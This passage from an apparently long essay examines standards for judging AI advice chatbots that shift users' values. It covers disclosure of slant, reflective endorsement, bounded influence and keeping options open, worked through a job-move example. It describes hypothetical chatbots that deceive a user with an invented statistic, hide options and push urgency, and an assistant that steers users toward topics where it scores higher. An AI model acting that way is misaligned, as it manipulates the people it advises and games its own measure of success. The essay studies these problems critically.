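How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds, so a company that finds few such cues in its chatbot's conversations cannot conclude that the chatbot has little influence. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a test on financial advice in the US may reveal little about health advice in India.

Everyone in these experiments received one-sided information, including the people who read cards, so the comparison cannot show what a slanted selection of true facts does by itself. The pro-move chatbot raised *w* through such a selection, and it is hard to say whether that counts as manipulation. Query theory predicts that the reasons a person considers first will influence her most. A chatbot could exploit this deliberately, but any conversation has to raise some reason first. Buijsman, Carter and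 Bermúdez (2025) note in *Autonomy by Design*, a paper on how AI decision support affects people's self-government, that some theories of manipulation emphasise the manipulator's intentions and others emphasise carelessness. A chatbot that dwells on careers out of habit might count as manipulative under the second kind of theory but not the first.

A test for process harm does not use the person's values, so an advisor cannot pass it by changing them. Testing for outcome harm brings back the circularity, because someone has to decide whether the change was bad for her, and that judgment may depend on the values the advisor changed. This problem affects law as well as experiments, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to.

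### Telling people about the slant

An advisor that cannot avoid a slant could at least disclose it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such a disclosure on 149 people from India and the US. Each participant wrote two short texts, such as one about a favourite food or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave, while the model GPT-4o suggested completions for their sentences.

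Some participants first saw a bar chart presented as the AI system's values. To make it, the researchers had put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to GPT-4o at least ten times each. They measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI system:

| Before writing | People | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the values questions themselves | 40 | 36% |
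| Saw the chart | 39 | 24% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the chart | 34 | Lower than 36%, but not significantly |
| Answered the questions, then saw the chart with their own answers beside it | 36 | Lower than 36%, but not significantly |

Reliance fell by an average of 20.1 per cent across the three groups that saw the chart. Most of the drop came from the group that saw only the chart, where reliance fell by 34.6 per cent. In the other two groups, it fell by roughly 13 per cent on average.

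The result is less secure than the average suggests. The group with the large drop also hadn't answered the values questions before writing, while the comparison group had. The fairest test of the chart compares people who answered the questions and then saw the chart with people who only answered the questions, and that difference was not significant. The main statistical test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

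Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that people relied on the system more appropriately. Most of its suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants may have rejected harmless suggestions along with slanted ones. The researchers also measured whose words people used, not whether their opinions changed. In the follow-up to the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, warning people about a slanted assistant did not reduce its effect on their attitudes.

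Gao and colleagues expected people to rely on the system least when they could compare its values with their own, but the comparison did not reduce reliance further. They suggest that the comparison may have made the system seem more like a person, or that a bar chart may have oversimplified people's values. Among those who saw a chart, people whose answers differed more from the system's relied on the system less. These people may have used the chart to decide what to reject, or they may simply have disliked the suggestions.

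This standard is not circular, because a disclosure can be accurate whatever the user's values are, but the disclosure is hard to use. Suppose the woman reads the pro-move chatbot's disclosure that its conversations raise *w* by 0.10 on average. If she now puts *w* at 0.50, she might subtract 0.10, get 0.40 and stay. But if the chatbot raised her *w* by only 0.03, the corrected figure is 0.47, which favours moving. To correct for the slant, she needs to know what her weight would have been without the chatbot, and she may have had no definite weight to begin with.

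### Weighing the reasons

Another standard looks at what the woman does with the advice. She meets it if she understands the reasons, considers them and would have rejected the advice had they been bad. Researchers could test this by giving similar people the same recommendation with either good or bad supporting reasons, then calculating

share who accept it with good reasons − share who accept it with bad reasons.

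If 80 per cent of people accept the well-supported version of the advice and 30 per cent accept the poorly supported one, the score is 50 points. If 80 per cent accept each version, the score is zero, and people are probably following the advisor rather than the reasons. Scoring this way requires someone to judge which reasons are good, but not to know which option is right.

An advisor can score highly without leaving the decision to the user. Suppose 80 per cent of people accept a good argument for moving, and 80 per cent of similar people accept an equally good argument for staying. Both groups have weighed the reasons, yet most people's decisions depended on which argument they heard. Thomas, the patient who would have agreed with his doctor either way, could be one of them. The test is therefore still partly circular, because an advisor that supplies most of the reasons influences the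 judgment meant to check its advice.

### When the options are on a par

For some decisions, it may be acceptable that good reasons could have led a person to either option. This is most plausible in what Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where the options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If moving and staying were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the new job would make moving better. If they are on a par, the woman could still reasonably choose either, even with the extra £100.

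Chang describes two ways to choose. A person can *drift* into an option, choosing it without putting herself behind any of its features. Or she can *commit* to an option by endorsing something it offers, which gives her what Chang calls a will-based reason. If the woman commits to becoming someone who builds things at work, moving becomes the better choice for her, though it was not before she committed.

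The value-consistency test has nothing to compare the advice with in such a case, because the woman had no trade-off weight, not even an unreported one, before she committed. By committing, she gives her career more weight than it had.

According to Villiger, a chatbot can help someone commit in two ways. It can prompt her to reflect and work out a new reason herself, or its text can contain a consideration that she adopts. Villiger accepts the second way as long as she recognises the consideration as a reason for herself, even though it could seem to hand over the authorship of her decision. In his view, language models do not think and so produce only text, which becomes a reason when a person endorses it. He cites Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who argue similarly that in medical decisions the source of a consideration does not matter as long as people reflect on it. For someone who only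 wants to drift, a chatbot's suggestion can serve as a coin toss.

However, a chatbot cannot calculate the answer, because there is no answer until the person commits. Villiger concludes more generally that if the values of the options do not already determine the rational choice, AI assistance does not change that. In easier decisions, AI can find facts faster, point out overlooked options and help people see how much an outcome matters to them.

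His account assumes rational users and AI systems free of bias. In real conversations, a person may sincerely endorse a reason only because the chatbot kept bringing it up. If asked, the woman will probably say her reason for moving is her own, whether she committed to it after reflection or absorbed it over the evening.

Villiger also suggests programming AI systems to flag possible cases of parity. The signs are that the values differ in kind, that neither dominates the other, and that the evidence about the person fits several explanations equally well. The job offer shows all three, so a chatbot should tell the woman that the decision may be one for her to settle by committing to one option. But someone who has not thought about the trade-off would show the same signs, so the flag would be a good reason to avoid pressing her, but not proof that the options are on a par.

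### Shifts that nobody notices

To tell a commitment from an absorbed opinion, we have to look at how it came about. Buijsman and colleagues take this approach to authenticity, the part of self-government that requires a person's values to be her own. Under older theories, authenticity depends on whether she endorses her motives now. They object that an inauthentic process may have produced the values behind that endorsement. At a minimum, they propose, she must be able to become aware of a change in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her central commitments.

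Their evidence that people miss such changes comes partly from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Only 10 per cent of participants noticed the writing assistant's slant when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it did not. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system, and kept making the same kind of error when they later worked without it. Those who had trusted the system more made more errors.

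Neither study shows a lasting change in anyone's values. Misclassifying an image is a mistake of fact, and the participants completed only one further task without help. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that small shifts accumulate over repeated use. If they are right, the people affected will be hard to help, because they will judge any correction by their new values.

Their main remedy is *positive friction*, which means slowing people down at points where they should reflect. A chatbot might have the woman write down her own reasons before it drafts an acceptance, or show her that her *w* has risen from 0.40 on Monday to 0.50 tonight. Showing her the change resembles what Lang's co-reasoning advisor does when it asks its user to explain sudden changes. The researchers acknowledge that friction needs more testing.

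They also want systems to adapt to each user's values rather than change the person. This would help users whose values differ from the largely Western values of many models, but it brings back the circularity. To adapt to the woman, the chatbot needs a record of her values. If it takes that record at the end of an evening in which it raised *w* to 0.50, it will adapt to a weight it helped produce.

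### Endorsing the choice later

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, requires that she not reject the result when she looks back. Let *τ* be the whole course of events, including what the system did, and *θ*(*T*) her preferences at the end. The limit is

*D*(*τ*, *θ*(*T*)) ≤ *ε*,

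where *D* measures her dissatisfaction and *ε* is the most that the designer will tolerate. *D* is high if she would now prefer some change to the course of events that was readily available.

Medical researchers measure something similar as decision regret, usually by asking patients later whether they would make the same choice again. This has the advantage that patients judge the decision after living with it, but their regret, like the result of a treatment, depends partly on luck.

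Endorsement can also be a product of the choice. Suppose again that *w* would rise to 0.60 after a year in the new city and fall to 0.30 after a year at home. To put numbers on *D*, let it be the number of points by which the rejected option beats the chosen one, or zero if it doesn't:

| Choice | *w* a year later | Moving | Staying | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.60 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.30 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 0 |

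She endorses either choice completely, so both meet the limit however small *ε* is. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when someone asks, and they mention judging endorsement over a longer period as an alternative. At her original *w* of 0.40, moving falls short of staying by 0.4 points, so its average shortfall over the two dates is 0.2. A designer who tolerates 0.1 would reject moving and one who tolerates 0.3 would accept it, and nothing about the woman determines which designer is right.

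The presence of regret is therefore more informative than its absence. Sharma and colleagues studied users who expressed such regret, saying of a chatbot's messages that "it wasn't me".

### Limits on how a system may change a person

Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits concerns conflict between the four layers of preference they describe: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. *Inner coherence* requires a system not to let these layers conflict too much over time:

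*D*(0) + *γD*(1) + *γ*²*D*(2) + … + *γ*ᵀ*D*(*T*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *D*(*t*) is the disagreement between the layers at time *t*, and *γ*, which is at most 1, allows later conflict to count for less. *D* can take several forms, and a simple one for a choice between two options is the share of pairs of layers that favour different options.

Suppose the woman has promised her partner not to move again, so her identity as someone who keeps promises favours staying, while the other three layers favour moving. Four layers make six pairs, and three of them disagree, so *D* is 0.5. If the conflict lasts three days and *γ* is 0.9, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405, or about 1.36. If a chatbot convinces her on the first evening that the promise no longer binds her, *D* falls to zero for the remaining two days and the total is only 0.5.

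A chatbot can therefore score well on coherence by talking her out of a commitment, and badly by reminding her of a promise she had forgotten, because the reminder creates a conflict she didn't feel before. The formula also counts conflict she already had before the conversation. Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people deliberate and to support their deeper commitments, but a low total does not show that the conflict ended in this way.

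Other limits would catch some of these cases. Under *bounded influence*, the designer compares the woman's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline, such as having no chatbot. The gap must stay below one limit at every moment, and the sum of the gaps must stay below another. Suppose *w* would have stayed at 0.40 without the chatbot, but the chatbot raises it by 0.01 a week for ten weeks. If the largest permitted gap is 0.05, the chatbot breaks the limit in the sixth week, although such a slow change might never have prompted Lang's advisor to ask for an explanation.

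This limit does not depend on whether she likes the change, so it avoids the circularity of endorsement. But the baseline requires an estimate of the values she would have had without the advice, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran would also let the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, it might be the influence of a human tutor, in which case a large change in the student could be acceptable.

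*Epistemic integrity* requires a system not to add to the factual errors behind a person's preferences. The made-up figure about couples violates this requirement even if it never changes *w*. The last limit, which Kanwal and Tran call *empowerment under uncertainty*, concerns the choices a person will still have later.

Kanwal and Tran do not claim that these are the only correct limits. They leave open how to measure most of the quantities and where to set the tolerances, so their proposal is a framework for designing tests, not yet a test. They usefully suggest that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A chatbot that someone consults every evening would face stricter limits than one that recommends a film.

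### Keeping options open

Robert Sugden rejects the idea of hidden true preferences, so he proposes judging what is good for people by an *opportunity criterion*. Under this criterion, it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she might want, even if her wants are inconsistent. In the simplest case, one set of options is at least as good as another if it contains everything in the other set. On this view, {moving, staying, delayed move} is better than {moving, staying}, and we don't need to know *w* to say so.

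Kanwal and Tran reach a similar position by arguing that the less sure a system is of what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve her ability to shape her own future. They add that this includes her ability to change her mind, so a system has not kept all her options open if it makes her unable to take some of them seriously, even if every option remains available.

An auditor could list the options a person had before and after the conversation, note which ones she knew about, and estimate how hard it would be to reverse each choice. The pro-stay chatbot does well by this measure because it tells the woman that she could delay the move. The pro-move chatbot urges her to accept at once, before she has learned of that option.

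The advisor cannot meet this standard by changing her weights, so the standard avoids circularity as long as one set contains the other. In most decisions, neither set contains the other. If she moves now, she gains opportunities in the new city but loses the shared home, and if she declines, she keeps the home but loses the job. Judging which loss is greater requires knowing what she cares about.

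Keeping options open can also be a mistake. A person who commits to a marriage or a career gives up alternatives, and on Chang's account the commitment itself may make that option best for her. Waiting can also lose her an option, as when an offer expires on Friday. The standard is more reasonable when applied to the advisor's behaviour than to the woman's choice. The advisor should not hide options, invent deadlines or push her into something irreversible while she is undecided, but the woman may close off as many options as she likes.

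### The norms of an advisor's role

Most of these restrictions are familiar from human professions. A good doctor or counsellor has duties that do not come from a particular client's wishes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow similar norms. They accept that matching a user's preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price. But when an assistant helps someone with many parts of her life, some of her preferences will conflict or change, and others will not have formed yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such an assistant should follow criteria that suit its task, its role and the ideal of a good assistant.

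They warn specifically against systems that steer people whose preferences between careers are incomplete into the careers the systems rate as best. This could happen, for example, if a system aims for a high total score. Suppose an assistant earns 8 points for a conversation about careers and 5 for one about relationships, because career questions are easier for it to answer well. Over ten conversations, it earns 65 points if the user divides them equally and 80 if she asks only about her career. It would gain by drawing her towards career questions, even if it didn't favour any particular job.

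To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system should compare outcomes only when the sequence of topics or instructions is the same. The system would then try to do well in whatever conversation the user starts, without preferring one conversation to another. They admit it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

Buijsman and colleagues consider the AI system's role in terms of how work is divided between people and AI. When an AI system does a task and a person only checks the result, the person tends to lose attention and skill. They cite a 2023 study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 per cent when a language model wrote the first draft. They prefer to give people and systems separate tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a patient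 had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists. *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), by the same three authors, concludes that the system's role remains crucial even when it tells users how uncertain it is.

Independent opinions are less useful in a career decision than in screening, because no test like a biopsy can show who was right. But the chatbot could check the woman's facts and look for overlooked options while she weighs the choice herself.

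A company could publish the norms for its advisor and have independent reviewers compare transcripts with them. For personal advice, the norms might include asking about everything the user says matters to her, and telling her when a question is hers to settle. Because the company sets the norms before the conversation, the chatbot cannot change them by changing what the user values. The remaining difficulty is choosing the chatbot's role, because the norms depend on it. A career coach may properly spend an evening discussing a client's prospects, but a general advisor may not, so a recruitment company could call its chatbot a coach to justify such conversations.

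### The verdicts on the two chatbots

Each chatbot meets some of the standards and fails others. The first row shows the value-consistency test with the woman's before-advice values, for comparison:

| Standard | Pro-move chatbot | Pro-stay chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches her before-advice values | Fails | Passes |
| No manipulation | Passes, unless one-sided emphasis counts | Fails |
| Disclosure of its slant | Passes | Fails |
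| She weighs the reasons | Passes, though it selected most of them | Fails |
| She endorses the choice later | Passes | Passes |
| Options stay open | Fails | Passes |
| Norms of its role | Fails as a personal advisor, may pass as a career coach | Fails |

The pro-stay chatbot gave advice that matched the values the woman started with, but it deceived her with an invented figure about couples, so she could not weigh the reasons properly. She might withdraw her later endorsement if she found out. The pro-move chatbot was honest but said little about her relationship. It also hurried her past the delayed move, which was the option with the highest score at both of her weights.

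Endorsement is the only one of the six standards that both chatbots clearly meet, and the one that making a choice can most easily produce. Companies can measure something like it just by asking users whether they were satisfied, but someone has to read the conversation to find invented facts, hidden options or an evening of one-sided advice.

Fixing these faults would not make the two chatbots agree. Suppose both now tell the truth, disclose their slants, discuss the woman's career and her relationship, and mention delaying the move, but the company refuses to allow a delay. One still recommends moving and the other staying, and each gives good reasons. If her options are on a par, both chatbots can be good advisors, and she can commit to either choice. But if she has long had a settled *w* of 0.20, staying scores 6.4 and moving 4.2, so the chatbot that recommends moving has given her the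 wrong advice even though it behaved properly.
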